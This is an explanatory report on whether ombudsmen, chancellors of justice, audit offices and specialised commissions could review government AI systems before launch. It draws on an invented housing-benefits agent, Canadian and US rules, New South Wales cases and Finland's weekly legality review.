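# Can Independent Legality Watchdogs Check Government Use of Advanced AI Before Launch?

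## What legality watchdogs are and when they could stop a government AI system

A legality watchdog is a public body, outside the department concerned, that checks whether government acts within the law. Ombudsmen, chancellors of justice, audit offices and specialised commissions do this work. They mostly carry out later review, which takes place after the event, when somebody complains or an auditor opens the files. Some can also supervise an activity and step in while it runs, which is review during use. A few examine a decision, a contract or a system before it takes effect, which is prior review. A binding finding stops the act until the government changes it or gets the finding overturned, but the government can ignore an advisory finding.

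Whether such bodies should clear government AI systems in advance has become a practical question, because governments now use AI nearly everywhere. According to the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), 35 of 36 countries in the OECD, a club of mostly wealthy states, use it in at least one area of government, though a single chatbot would be enough to count. Figures from the United States give a better sense of volume. Federal agencies listed 3,611 AI use cases for 2025 and had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Many of these are simple tools that sort documents or summarise text. The difficult ones involve advanced AI, meaning general-purpose models that can do many tasks, and agents, which use such models to plan their own steps and operate other software to reach a goal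 set by a person.

### Four kinds of watchdog

An ombudsman is an independent official, usually appointed by parliament, who investigates complaints against public bodies and recommends remedies. Sweden created the office in its 1809 constitution so that parliament could monitor the executive, according to the Swedish Parliamentary Ombudsmen's *The Office was established in 1809*. Early ombudsmen prosecuted officials, but over two centuries the role shifted towards advice and criticism. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe's members on constitutional law, counted such offices in more than 140 states in its *Principles on the Protection and Promotion of the Ombudsman Institution* (2019). It wants ombudsmen to cover public administration at every level, including private firms that deliver public services, and to have an enforceable right to see documents and databases.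 It also says they should be able to make recommendations and demand a reply. None of the powers it lists would let an ombudsman halt a decision.

A chancellor of justice is an independent law officer who oversees the legality of public acts. Finland, Sweden and Estonia each have one, with powers that differ by country. Charles XII of Sweden set up the office from Turkey in 1713, after almost 13 years abroad, because his administration at home had fallen into disarray. Sweden later modelled its ombudsman on it. Chancellors are usually closer to government than ombudsmen are. In Finland the two offices have largely the same powers, but the chancellor has the special task of overseeing the government itself, according to the Parliamentary Ombudsman of Finland's *The Ombudsman and the Chancellor of Justice*. The Estonian chancellor's main duty, under the act published in the state gazette, Riigi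 Teataja, is to review whether legislation complies with the constitution.

An audit office is the state's independent external auditor, and in some countries it is a court. Audit offices grew partly out of parliaments' wish to watch the executive. A Swedish law of 1810, for example, provided for elected auditors to examine the civil service, the central bank and the national debt office. Every audit office reviews spending afterward (post-audit), and in some countries it also reviews spending before the money goes out (pre-audit). According to *The Lima Declaration* (1977), the auditing principles of INTOSAI, the worldwide association of audit offices, pre-audit can prevent damage but creates an excessive amount of work and blurs who is responsible for the decision. Some offices go further and hold a power of prior approval over spending. Without their legality clearance, a contract or decree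 has no effect or the treasury may not pay.

Specialised commissions oversee one subject, such as surveillance or personal data, under a statute written for the purpose. The German state of Hesse set an early model with its data protection law of 1970, which created an independent commissioner to supervise the state's computerised files. The data protection authorities that followed are now the most common type, and public bodies must consult them before starting some high-risk processing. Commissions for AI are much rarer. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 135 countries and found independent oversight bodies in only 28. Campaigners want new ones in several places, including Britain, where *AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), a paper for the Open Rights Group, proposes an authority with enforcement powers that would answer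 to Parliament.

### Legality and merits

Checking legality means asking whether the law allows an act and whether officials followed the legally required procedure, while judging the merits means asking whether the act is wise. *Constitutional Foundations* (2024), from Finland's Office of the Chancellor of Justice, illustrates the difference with senior appointments. The chancellor checks that the ministry advertised the post, kept to the qualification requirements and compared the applicants equally and without discrimination, but does not decide which of the top candidates should get the job.

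For an AI system, the legality questions would include whether any statute lets software decide, whether a person can learn the reasons for a refusal and appeal it, and whether the system discriminates. Questions of merits include whether the system is worth the money and whether simpler software or more staff would do better. The OECD's *Enablers, guardrails and engagement for unlocking trustworthy AI* urges governments to settle these merits questions themselves early on, since people often start with the technology and then look for a problem to solve with it.

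The line between an unlawful system and a merely poor one is less clear than the Finnish example suggests. A system that wrongly refuses one applicant in five has arguably broken the agency's duty to decide on correct facts, while one that wrongly refuses one in a thousand is only imperfect, and no statute sets the error rate at which a breach begins. Audit offices openly examine both legality and merit, because INTOSAI treats performance audit, which looks at economy and effectiveness, as equal in importance to legality audit. In prior review, the distinction matters most when the watchdog's finding is binding. A watchdog that blocks an unlawful system enforces what parliament enacted, but if it blocks a system for being a poor idea, it takes over a decision that belongs to ministers.

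### An invented benefits agency

Suppose a national agency that pays housing support has fallen behind with its claims. It wants an AI agent to read each application, compare it with income records and draft the decision. Caseworkers will check the drafts in complicated cases. In simple ones the agent will issue the decision itself, and no official will read the letter before it goes out. The agency already rents computing and office software from a large cloud supplier, which sells the agent as an add-on, so nobody needs to run a tender. Someone in the IT department amends the existing contract and switches the agent on.

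The agency is invented, but it is mostly plausible. The World Economic Forum (2026) lists eligibility assessment and permit issuance among the natural tasks for government agents. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that just over half of the US Social Security Administration's reported AI use cases, 17 in all, already support service delivery and benefits processing. *Governing with agentic AI*, by government officials from several countries in the OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government (2026), describes a shift under way from tools that support decisions to systems that act. Staff shortages push in the same direction. An IT official at the US Agriculture Department made the judgement in the headline of Will (2026), *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*.

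### Where somebody could stop it

A watchdog's earliest chance to stop a system comes when the government seeks legal authority for it. If existing law does not let software decide claims, ministers must draft a law that does, and a watchdog that reads drafts can object before anybody has spent money. But the agency's lawyers may conclude that no new law is needed, which leaves the watchdog no draft to read. For example, if the statute leaves the decision to "the agency", they can argue that the agency's software counts as the agency.

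At the budget stage, parliament or the finance ministry can refuse the money, though they seldom see details of the system it would pay for. American agencies start budgeting a year and a half before the fiscal year begins, so, as Brookings points out, they have to forecast a technology that changes much faster than that.

An audit office that must approve spending in advance has a chance to stop an AI system when the government buys it. Governments buy much of their AI under contract. Mackenzie-Gray Scott puts the British public sector's total at over 1,500 AI contracts, worth a reported £3.35 billion. In the United States, contractors helped develop 72% of the fully deployed use cases for which agencies gave development details. But the benefits agent is an add-on to a contract signed years ago, and it may cost too little to need approval or may count as a minor variation.

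An impact assessment is a document in which the agency deploying an AI system sets out the system's legal basis, risks and safeguards before use. The agency writes the assessment itself, so it can stop a system only if an outsider reads it and has the power to act on it. American rules require assessments, testing and monitoring for "high-impact" AI, but Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation in 2025 lacked some of the required information about risk. An outsider cannot tell from a blank in an inventory whether the agency skipped the safeguard.

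Agencies also decide which uses count as high-impact. The current American definition covers AI that forms "the principal basis" for an outcome, while the previous one also covered AI that significantly influenced it. Between 2024 and 2025, agencies downgraded 32 uses, including nine in law enforcement at the Justice Department. In more than half of the cases, they said the AI did not form the principal basis for a decision. The benefits agency could make the same argument about every draft that a caseworker signs.

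For legal purposes, it makes more sense to define launch as the moment a system first affects real people or real decisions, even in a live trial that the agency regards as a rehearsal. Running the agent on last year's closed files would not count as a launch, but trying it on 500 current applicants in one town would, and a watchdog that waited for the national roll-out would be too late for those applicants. It is hard to say how many such trials there are. Nearly 60% of American use cases with a known status are pilots or projects awaiting deployment, but that figure combines systems that already affect the public with systems that affect nobody.

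After launch, a watchdog could still stop a system when it undergoes a material change, meaning a new model, new data, a new purpose or more autonomy on a scale that calls for a fresh review. The benefits agency might extend the agent from housing support to disability claims, or widen the class of "simple" cases. Mackenzie-Gray Scott proposes two measures for this stage. Use-case authorisation ties approval to a stated purpose, so the agency must ask again before it repurposes the system. Sunset clauses make approval of a high-risk system lapse after a fixed time unless the authorities renew it.

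### Why general-purpose models fit this badly

Prior review developed to check single acts, such as an appointment, a decree or a contract for a bridge. The reviewer reads a finished file and approves or rejects the act. If the reviewer approves it, the government does what the file describes.

An agency buys a general-purpose model once, often as part of another product. Robert Opp of the UN Development Programme, in his foreword to the index by Adams and colleagues, writes that adoption rarely comes in one visible deployment moment and instead accumulates through procurement systems, vendor platforms and enterprise software. There may therefore never be a point at which anyone has a file to submit for review. Staff then put the model to many uses. A model that drafts housing decisions can also summarise medical reports, flag suspected fraud and answer complaints about its own drafts. Under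 *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), from the White House budget office (OMB), US agencies report certain widely used commercial AI in consolidated form, apart from their inventory of individual uses. That is reasonable for an ordinary office assistant, but a reviewer can learn little from a consolidated entry about what staff do with the tool. The supplier also keeps changing the model, so the version a watchdog cleared may be replaced within months.

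A reviewer can also learn less from the file than before. Administrators can trace the logic of an ordinary database query step by step when it gives an odd result, but Brookings notes that when an AI system suggests refusing a benefit, its reasoning may be hard to explain or even to reproduce.

Prior review is still possible despite these problems. Governments have always amended contracts and patched software, and a watchdog can approve a specific use instead of a model, such as an agent that handles housing claims up to a set sum, with a set route of appeal. The difficulty is the number of files. American agencies classed 445 of their AI uses as high-impact in 2025, about 12% of the total. A reviewer who took only those would have one file to read for each, plus another for every material change, compared with more than 3,600 for a reviewer who took everything. The smaller number looks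 manageable for a well-staffed office, but it depends on the agencies' own classification, which is the weak point of the impact assessment stage.

### Five questions for comparing watchdogs

The answers to five questions are a better guide to what a watchdog could do about the benefits agent than its title is.

1. Must the case reach them? An ombudsman usually acts on a complaint or picks a subject on his or her own initiative. Applicants who do not know that software refused them are unlikely to complain about the software. A duty on the agency to refer the system removes that element of luck, provided that the agency cannot define its way out of the duty.

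2. Does it reach them before launch? A compulsory referral still comes too late if it falls due at national roll-out and the trial used real applicants.

3. Is their finding binding? Finland's chancellor can tell ministers that a decision is unlawful and have the objection entered in the minutes, but cannot obstruct the decision. Force also affects who carries the blame. Under INTOSAI's principles a government is solely responsible for what it does and cannot excuse itself by pointing to an auditor's findings, unless those findings are enforceable judgments. So an advisory all-clear would not shield the benefits agency if the agent later turned out to act unlawfully. A binding one might, which is a reason for some watchdogs not to want the power.

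4. How wide is their remit? Audit offices follow money, data protection authorities follow personal data, and a chancellor who reads cabinet papers sees what goes to cabinet. The benefits agent costs little and needs no cabinet decision, so of these three the data protection authority is the likeliest to meet it, and its concern is with the data more than with whether the agency has decided claims lawfully.

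5. Can anyone overrule them? Almost always somebody can, and who it is makes a large difference. An appeal to a court keeps the argument about law. Parliament can change the statute in public. If the minister in charge of the benefits agency can set the finding aside with a signature, the watchdog has delayed the agent by however long it takes to sign.

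## Three views on who should check government AI, and when

Hardly anybody argues that the benefits agency should switch on its agent with no check at all. People disagree about who should do the checking, when, and whether the checker may refuse approval. One camp wants an independent body to clear important systems before launch. Another wants watchdogs to advise early and then supervise the system while it runs, without a veto. A third would leave the check to the department that deploys the system, subject to oversight by parliament and the courts. Not everyone fits into one camp. The ombudsman of New South Wales, Australia, has supplied some of the best arguments for clearance and also some good reasons to doubt that an office like his could do it.

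### Clearance before launch

The case starts from scale. A caseworker who misreads the housing statute gets some of her own claims wrong, but software that misreads it gets every claim of that type wrong until somebody notices. Revenue NSW collects fines for the state and can issue garnishee orders, which take unpaid debts directly from people's bank accounts. According to IDM's *NSW Automated Debt Recovery System Failed Legal Standards*, it issued 6,905 of these orders in 2010-11 and 1,517,748 in 2017-18, and the Ombudsman eventually found that its use of the automated system had been contrary to law until March 2019.

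The people who complained to the Ombudsman, Paul Miller, about losing their money never mentioned automation. "They didn't even know about it," he said, as Information Age's *NSW bank-raiding AI was unlawful* reported. The NSW Ombudsman's *The new machinery of government* (2021) gives four reasons why people seldom challenge such errors. Agencies do not routinely tell them that a machine was involved. The technology is complex enough to hide a mistake even from someone who receives intelligible reasons. The errors tend to be systemic, so any one person is less likely to bring a challenge, presumably because nobody stands out as badly treated. And governments have often used these tools on poorer or more vulnerable people, who have less capacity to fight. Courts and tribunals generally cannot rule until someone brings a challenge, so they may hear of the problem late or never.

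Some politicians also see this as a matter of fairness. Victoria Collins, the Liberal Democrat technology spokesperson in the British parliament, insists in a foreword to Mackenzie-Gray Scott's Open Rights Group paper that the burden of finding and challenging harmful systems must not fall on individual members of the public.

The remaining argument is about money and dependence. Allison Gardner, another MP who wrote a foreword, worries that government AI contracts will cause "long term lock-in costs". The total value of British public-sector AI contracts grew by more than 800% between 2018 and 2025. If a court found the housing agent unlawful two years after launch, the agency might already have let its experienced caseworkers go. It would then have to rebuild that office to comply with an order to stop using the agent. British Columbia's Ombudsperson, Jay Chalke, warned in *Implications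 and Challenges of AI for Parliamentary Ombuds Work in Canada* that governments were exposing the public to harms "far more difficult to remedy than to prevent".

The point about dependence is a good one, but it supports a check earlier than launch. By the time a system is ready to go live, the agency has already signed the contract and spent much of the money, so a reviewer who refuses approval will face heavy pressure to find a way round the objection. Anyone who takes lock-in seriously should probably want the reviewer to see the plan before the agency buys the system.

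The camp's proposals vary. Gardner thinks regulation should stop the deployment of systems that are likely to pose a high risk to human rights. Siân Berry, a Green MP, complains that powerful systems go live first and are questioned only later, if at all, and she wants that order reversed. Chalke proposes a combined fairness and privacy assessment before use, compulsory review of it by oversight bodies, and proactive audits once the system is running. He does not ask for a veto. Mackenzie-Gray Scott also cites a YouGov survey in which 87% of respondents backed a law requiring AI developers to prove their systems safe before release. The question was about developers and safety, so the result is weak evidence that people want a legality watchdog to approve a department's software.

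There is better evidence that outside checks are rare now. A survey that Miller's office published in 2024 found more than 275 automated systems in the state and "little evidence of any external or independent assessment", according to iTnews' *More than 275 AI and automated decision tools in NSW public sector*. Agencies had mostly relied on their own security tests, in-house legal advice and privacy assessments.

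The same survey shows how hard a clearing body's job would be, since it could not clear systems that nobody referred to it. According to the NSW Ombudsman's *A map of automated decision-making in the NSW Public Sector* (2024), agencies took part voluntarily, and the researchers had little means of verifying their answers. Few departments seemed to have a unit that could see all of their own systems, and some officials wrongly assumed that a system with a human somewhere in the process did not count as automated.

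### What the New South Wales Ombudsman suggested

Miller's office has raised independent checks before deployment as a possibility, and the wording is careful enough to be worth following closely.

The 2021 report works through an imaginary case in which a transport agency automates driver licences. At present the law gives the agency's head, the Secretary, the job of deciding each application, and hundreds of front-line officers do so on the Secretary's behalf. Parliament could replace that job with one of approving a machine that issues licences. The law would then apply to a single decision by an accountable person, and officials would no longer need to argue that a computer's output was their own decision. The report acknowledges that people wrongly refused a licence might have fewer legal remedies, which it considers a major drawback. To guard against this, Parliament "might also consider"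 further requirements, including that external auditors examine the machine's legality and technology before deployment and at regular intervals afterwards, and publish their findings. The last chapter leaves wider reform open, "simply asking the question" whether existing laws and institutions are adequate.

The NSW Ombudsman's later *Submission to Portfolio Committee No. 1* puts the idea to a parliamentary inquiry into AI in more general terms. The Ombudsman raises mandatory audits only as a possibility, asking whether Parliament should consider a governance framework that "may" include certain requirements. These "could include" minimum accuracy standards, routes of internal review, and "mandatory pre-deployment legal audits by an independent body".

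The Ombudsman did not name the body or say what would happen to a system that failed, so calling this a recommendation would overstate it. An audit can embarrass an agency into fixing its software even if the auditor has no power to block the software. In the licence example, an outside body audits the machine, but the Secretary of the agency still approves it. Miller did not ask for the job himself. His office called its own role necessary but insufficient, and acknowledged that ombudsmen lack the deep technical skills and resources that some AI investigations may require.

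Still, the suggestion addresses a real gap. New South Wales already had an AI assurance framework, under which agencies assessed their own projects. The framework covered AI projects that cost more than A$5 million, drew on a particular state fund, or still carried a mid-range or higher risk after mitigation. The Ombudsman could find no public information on how many agencies had completed the assessments or sent them to the government's review committee. He also pointed out that an agency could satisfy the framework without establishing whether its use of AI was consistent with the statute it was administering, which is what a legality watchdog would check.

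### Supervision without a veto

Australia has produced a firmer proposal for a central review body, and it leans towards supervision. After Robodebt, an automated system that raised incorrect debts against welfare recipients, a Royal Commission recommended a new or expanded body with the power to "monitor and audit" automated decisions, as iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reported. Monitoring and auditing both suit a system that already exists. The commission wanted the body to look at technical aspects, fairness, bias and ease of use. It did not list lawfulness, which is odd given the history, although it separately urged the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation. The Netherlands has similarly moved some oversight of its intelligence services from approval beforehand to supervision during an operation.

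The main argument for this approach is that many harms appear only in use. The Ombudsman's 2021 report gives an example from Australia's register of business names. The law forbids registering a name that is "identical or nearly identical" to one already taken, and a computer applies that test using about 14 rules drawn from an official determination. It accepted Central Coast Surf Academy although Central Coast Surf School was already registered, and Perth Martial Arts Centre alongside Perth Martial Arts Academy. When people challenged these and four similar registrations, a tribunal upheld all six because the program had applied the rules faithfully, though its members conceded that such outcomes could be "quite absurd". In three other cases, the tribunal decided that the ordinary meaning of "nearly identical" still mattered and overturned the computer's decisions.

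A lawyer who had compared the code with the determination before launch would probably have passed it. The problem became obvious only when real businesses with confusingly similar names appeared. A general-purpose model leaves more room for such surprises because nobody writes down its rules. The housing agent might do well on last year's files but misread letters from applicants whose circumstances those files did not include.

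But some faults, including some of the most serious, can be found from a written description of the system. When Miller's office doubted whether Revenue NSW could lawfully automate its garnishee orders, it and the agency prepared a statement of facts about how the agency used its software. The office sent this to senior counsel, who compared it with the statute and confirmed the doubts. Somebody could have done most of this work before the first automated order went out.

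So a legal reading before launch and supervision afterwards seem to catch different faults. A legal reading can show that an agency has no authority to let software decide, but it will be much worse at showing how often the software is wrong or whom it treats worse. People who favour supervision can accept this, since early advice is part of what they propose. A watchdog could read the housing agency's plan and warn that the statute seems to require an official to decide. The camps disagree only about what should happen if the agency goes ahead despite the warning.

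In the garnishee case, Revenue NSW worked with the Ombudsman after the complaints arrived and changed the system to take account of hardship and vulnerability, but the Ombudsman reported in 2021 that the changes did not appear to have fully settled the legal concerns. This suggests that an agency can adopt advice about fairness more easily than advice that it lacks the power to run the system at all.

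### Can an auditor judge a system it approved?

Opponents of clearance also argue that an approver cannot later be an impartial judge. If the audit office clears the housing agent in March and complaints arrive in November, the same office has to decide whether the agent is lawful. A finding against the agency would also be a finding against the office's own decision. Accountants call this a self-review threat and have rules against it in their own work. On this view, an audit office that wants to be free to criticise should refuse to approve anything.

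The Lima Declaration is a natural test of the argument because audit offices wrote it for themselves and, as INTOSAI notes, the UN General Assembly has recognised its principles. It supports the argument less than one might expect. INTOSAI sees two drawbacks in pre-audit, its workload and its blurring of responsibility, and neither is a loss of impartiality. The declaration also calls post-audit indispensable for every audit office "regardless of whether or not it also carries out pre-audits", so its drafters expected some offices to do both. It treats effective pre-audit as indispensable to the sound management of public money, but allows a different audit institution to carry it out.

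The rule closest to the self-review argument concerns expert opinions. Audit offices may give these to parliament and the administration, for example on draft laws, but this work must not anticipate future audit findings or interfere with audits. The same worry therefore applies to early advice, which the supervision camp recommends in place of clearance. If an auditor informally tells an agency in March that its AI agent looks fine, auditing that agent in November will be just as awkward as if the auditor had signed a certificate. It may be even more awkward, since a certificate at least records what the auditor saw.

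The self-review argument therefore supports having one body approve and another audit, but it is a poor reason to have no clearance at all. However, Adnene Maali of Qatar's State Audit Bureau writes in *Leveraging AI to Transform the Ex-Ante Audits of Government Procurement Contracts* that when an audit office later disagrees with another body's approval, this can lead to delays or legal challenges, especially if the government has already committed significant resources. An agency that relied on the approval will feel badly treated, with some reason. Still, the second body is only useful if it can disagree with the first.

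### Leaving the check with those who decide

The strongest reason to leave the check inside government is that a binding outside clearance blurs responsibility, a problem INTOSAI did list. If the housing agent turns out to be unlawful, the public should be able to blame the minister, but the clearance could give the minister an excuse. It may also make officials less careful, because they can rely on the outside reviewer to find mistakes.

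Canada has the most developed version of this approach. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires the official in charge of a programme to complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before an automated decision system goes into production. The programme must also involve the department's lawyers from the concept stage, test for bias, and tell people that it will use software in the decision. The assessment sorts each system into one of four levels, and the 2023 text of the directive sets stricter conditions for the higher ones.

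| Level | Expected effects | May software decide alone? | Who approves launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Reversible and brief | Yes | No special approval |
| II | Likely reversible and short-term | Yes | No special approval |
| III | Ongoing, can be difficult to reverse | No, a person must decide | The department's most senior official |
| IV | Irreversible and perpetual | No, a person must decide | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

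Above the lowest level, the department must also consult at least one qualified expert and publish the review or a summary of it. The department chooses the expert, who can be a university researcher, an official from another public body or a contractor with relevant expertise.

No level requires an independent watchdog to agree. The Treasury Board is outside the department, but it is made up of ministers. Much also depends on the score, which the department assigns. If the housing agency rates its agent at level II, the agent may decide simple claims alone and nobody needs to sign anything. At level III, a person would have to make every final decision, which would end the plan for automatic letters. That difference could affect the agency's answers even if it is honest.

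The Canadian system still has strengths. The published assessments give outsiders something to criticise. A significant change to a system requires a new assessment, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Where the software is proprietary, departments must ensure that the government keeps the right to test it for an audit or a court case, and to let outside parties do so, which would help any later reviewer. In June 2025 the government amended the directive to strengthen senior accountability, testing and monitoring, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. Chalke, writing about an earlier version, thought its rules were moving in the right direction but that oversight and enforcement remained an issue.

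The American rules keep the check even closer to the people who want the system. They come from two White House budget office memoranda, one on using AI and one on buying it. The first, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), tells agencies to cut "bureaucratic bottlenecks" and lets agency heads delegate the acceptance of risk to officials throughout the organisation. Its minimum practices for high-impact AI require agencies to assess, test and monitor systems, train human overseers, and offer affected people a remedy or appeal. Agencies must stop or pause a system that does not comply, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*.

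An agency's own Chief AI Officer may also waive these practices for a particular use. The agency must publicly report and justify the waiver, which is a real constraint, but no outsider has to approve it. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* describes Chief AI Officers as responsible both for compliance and for championing the agency's AI strategy, and MeriTalk reported that a White House fact sheet recast them as "change agents and AI advocates". An official with that brief may still refuse waivers conscientiously, but the role offers very little independence.

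Defenders of internal checks can reply that parliament and the courts supply the independence. Parliaments sometimes do. When the New South Wales government introduced a bill on cameras that detect drivers using phones, it did little more than make drivers prove their innocence in court. Members raised concerns about privacy, data security and algorithmic bias, and proposed amendments, though by late 2021 the bill appeared to have stalled. Australia's Migration Act is less encouraging. One provision treats a computer's output as the minister's decision, and lets the minister substitute a different decision only if the program "was not functioning correctly" and the new decision is more favourable to the person. The minister presumably could not use this power when a program works as designed but applies a mistaken reading of the law.

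Courts are independent, but they step in late and only if somebody brings a case. The American memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a refused claimant could not sue simply because the agency skipped its impact assessment. The claimant would have to show that the agency broke some other law.

To make the courts' role work, Nicholas Caputo's *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) would require agencies to keep a dossier on each AI system, recording its purpose, evaluations, monitoring and versions. An update that in effect changed the rule the system applies would need a new legal process. Judges would then check whether the agency had audited its AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, and defer to the agency if it had. Because one audit can cover thousands of decisions, the cost of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of decisions. Caputo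 worries more broadly that procedural safeguards pile up until government can neither act nor explain itself. He mentions a recent American air-quality standard for which changing a single number took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page preamble.

Caputo's scheme depends on the quality of an audit that the agency itself commissions. An independent auditor would make the scheme stronger and bring it close to a possibility Miller raised. The scheme would still need a claimant to take the matter to court.

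Opponents of vetoes can also cite a comparison of Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates. *The Future of AI in the GCC Post-NPM Landscape* (Albous, Alboloushi and Lacheret, 2025) draws on 62 public documents and 39 interviews with officials. The Emirates, where authority is concentrated, turned pilots into hundreds of working services. Kuwait had similar funding, but veto power was spread across its government. Each ministry could refuse to share data, for example, and projects stayed at the pilot stage. This should worry anyone who wants to add another veto, but it is weaker evidence against a legality watchdog, because Kuwait's vetoes belonged to ministries guarding their own data, and unspent AI budgets and weak sanctions also held projects back. The researchers also found that efficiency served the public only where enforceable safeguards backed it.

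### Where the views part

The camps part on six points, and most of them are matters of fact that existing institutions can throw some light on.

Clearance before launch depends first on legal power, because it means little unless the watchdog's finding can stop a launch. Supervision needs different powers, mainly access to the running system and the right to order changes. Without the right to order changes, the watchdog can only advise. Trusting departments requires no new watchdog powers, but it does require courts that people can actually use.

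The camps also expect different results. The case for outside checks would be much stronger if watchdogs that examined government algorithms found serious illegality that departments had missed, and found it in time. It would be weaker if they mainly confirmed what journalists and claimants had already uncovered.

The usual objection to clearance is that it causes delay. How serious this is depends on how long approval takes, whether there is a deadline, and whether the reviewer sees only the systems that need review.

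Every approach has trouble with systems that change. A clearance covers only the version the reviewer examined. Canada's published assessment has the same limit, and an American audit file would also become outdated. In principle, supervision handles changes best, provided that someone tells the supervisor about them.

Internal and external checkers both face limits on their independence. An internal checker answers to the people who want the system, while an external one depends on the government for appointments and money. An external checker with a real veto may also attract more political attention than it did when it only gave advice. The problem has recently grown in the United States, because the Supreme Court ended Congress's power to protect the heads of expert agencies from removal by the president. The president could therefore probably dismiss the head of a clearing body inside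 the executive branch.

Miller's admission about ombudsmen's skills probably applies to most legality watchdogs. It weakens the case for clearance most, since a body that cannot understand a system should not certify it. But a department that buys its AI agent as an add-on from a cloud supplier may not understand it much better than the watchdog does.

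## What ombudsmen and chancellors of justice can do before launch

Very few ombudsmen or chancellors have any legal power over a decision before it takes effect. Finland's Chancellor of Justice comes closest. His office reads the government's papers every week and he sits in its meetings, but ministers can overrule him. Denmark's Ombudsman does not sit in government meetings, but he has influenced government software by turning his findings in old cases into requirements for new systems.

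### Finland's weekly review

While a Finnish ministry is drafting a bill, it can ask the chancellor of justice for an opinion, or he can examine the draft on his own initiative. He does not help write the bill, but he then checks whether the ministry followed his comments. He reviews a bill at the latest when it reaches the plenary session, the formal meeting at which ministers decide together.

Every week his staff also read the other papers, including decrees, appointments and treaties, for that session and the separate session with the president. According to Finland's Office of the Chancellor of Justice, the reviewers look at legal questions of competence, procedure and the conditions for taking the decision. The rapporteur, the civil servant who will present the matter, corrects any faults they find. If necessary, the government postpones the session, according to the Finnish Ministry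 of Social Affairs and Health's *Chancellor of Justice*.

Finnish rapporteurs have a personal reason to heed the chancellor's warnings. Under the constitution, they share legal responsibility for a decision made on their presentation unless they record their disagreement.

The chancellor must attend the session and also sits in on the ministers' evening sessions and informal negotiations. If he believes a decision is unlawful, he tells the ministers and gives his reasons. If they ignore him, he has his comment entered in the minutes. Afterwards he checks the minutes and handles any complaints about the decision.

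### If ministers go ahead anyway

If a minister ignores the chancellor's objection, the decision still takes effect. The chancellor can then report the minister to parliament's Constitutional Law Committee, which examines whether the minister acted unlawfully. Parliament hears the minister's explanation, considers the committee's opinion and decides whether to bring a charge. If it does, the Prosecutor-General argues the case in the High Court of Impeachment, a special court that tries ministers. The objection does not suspend the decision in the meantime.

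The rule for the president is stricter. If the president makes an unlawful decision, the government must obtain a statement from the chancellor, tell the president that the decision cannot be implemented, and propose that the president amend or revoke it. This comes much closer to a binding legality check, although the government, rather than the chancellor, refuses to carry out the decision. The rule is unlikely to matter for AI, because the president does not buy systems such as benefits software.

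The chancellor can act against agencies and their staff without parliament. He can reprimand an official, order a criminal investigation, prosecute serious unlawful conduct or recommend compensation. He can also demand any information he needs, including confidential files. He cannot annul an agency's decision or order it to switch off a system.

### How much the review catches

In 2024 the office handled 138 requests for opinions on legislative proposals, issued 66 opinions and made 26 preliminary examinations of draft bills, according to the European Network of Ombudsmen's *The annual Report of the Chancellor of Justice for 2024 released* (2025). It also examined 1,498 matters before plenary sessions and 400 before sessions with the president, about 36 a week in total. It asked for corrections 398 times, which is 21% of the matters examined. Of those requests, 73% concerned legal points.

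The office found a legal fault in roughly 15% of the papers that ministries thought were ready for a decision. It is hard to say how serious the faults were, because a wrong section number and a missing legal power would presumably both count. But the office found something to correct nearly 300 times in a year, even though the ministries have their own lawyers.

The newest annual report covers 2025, and parliament debated it on 21 May 2026. According to the minutes, the Parliament of Finland's *Punkt i protokollet PR 53/2026 rd* (2026), the new chancellor, Janne Salminen, said his office had issued more opinions and made more preliminary examinations than the year before. He gave no figures, but said that complaints had come in faster than the office resolved them, that they took slightly longer to handle, and that clearly more cases were pending at the end of the year than in the previous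 few years. If the chancellor also had to examine AI systems in advance, that work would add to this backlog.

There is some evidence that ministers listen. Aki Lindén, a Social Democrat member, spoke in the same debate about the regional authorities that run Finland's health and social care, which had to cover large deficits by a fixed deadline. The previous chancellor, Tuomas Pöysti, had advised that people's constitutional right to services must be secured and that the deadline could be reconsidered. The government later drafted a bill to extend the deadline, which parliament was considering at the time of the debate. Lindén called the chancellor's role decisive. That may be too strong, because Lindén's party is in opposition and the regions' finances gave the government other reasons to act, but the bill did follow the chancellor's advisory opinion.

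The review also lets flawed bills through. In *Valtioneuvoston oikeuskanslerin kertomus vuodelta 2024* (2026), its response to the chancellor's report for 2024, the Finnish Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee wrote that it had recently had to point out unclear bills and gaps in their constitutional reasoning. The chancellor's office had already reviewed these bills, as it does every government bill before it goes to parliament. Ministers may have ignored its objections, or nobody may have noticed the problems.

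### The chancellor's duty to watch automation

In October 2022 a reform divided work between Finland's two legality watchdogs. The Parliamentary Ombudsman took over more of the individual complaints, while the Chancellor of Justice received the special task of supervising how authorities develop and run automated systems. He can examine serious errors in development, whether the authority consulted the people who would use the system, and who is legally responsible for its decisions. Because his task covers development, he can ask questions before a system goes live, but agencies do not have to submit their systems to him for approval.

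Pöysti argues for early review in an essay in the Chancellor of Justice of Finland's *Valtioneuvoston oikeuskanslerin kertomus vuodelta 2024* (2025). He starts from an idea in Norwegian legal writing of the 1970s that designing a computer system continues the work of the legislature. Someone has to turn a statute into fields, menus and rules before a computer can apply it, and whoever does this decides in practice what the statute gives people. Once the system is running, it repeats any mistake and is expensive to repair. He therefore counts the separation between drafting laws and building systems among the main current risks in Finland's digital government.

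One of the complaints he cites shows how this happens. The designers of an employment office's online service seem to have assumed that every customer was applying for unemployment benefit. When one customer was not, the form routed the case wrongly, and staff did not correct it although the customer tried to sort it out. The office then issued an opinion that the customer was entitled to a benefit they had not requested, which used up their chance to take short courses later while receiving unemployment benefit. A lawyer who had tested the form on a few unusual cases before launch would have had a good chance of spotting the problem.

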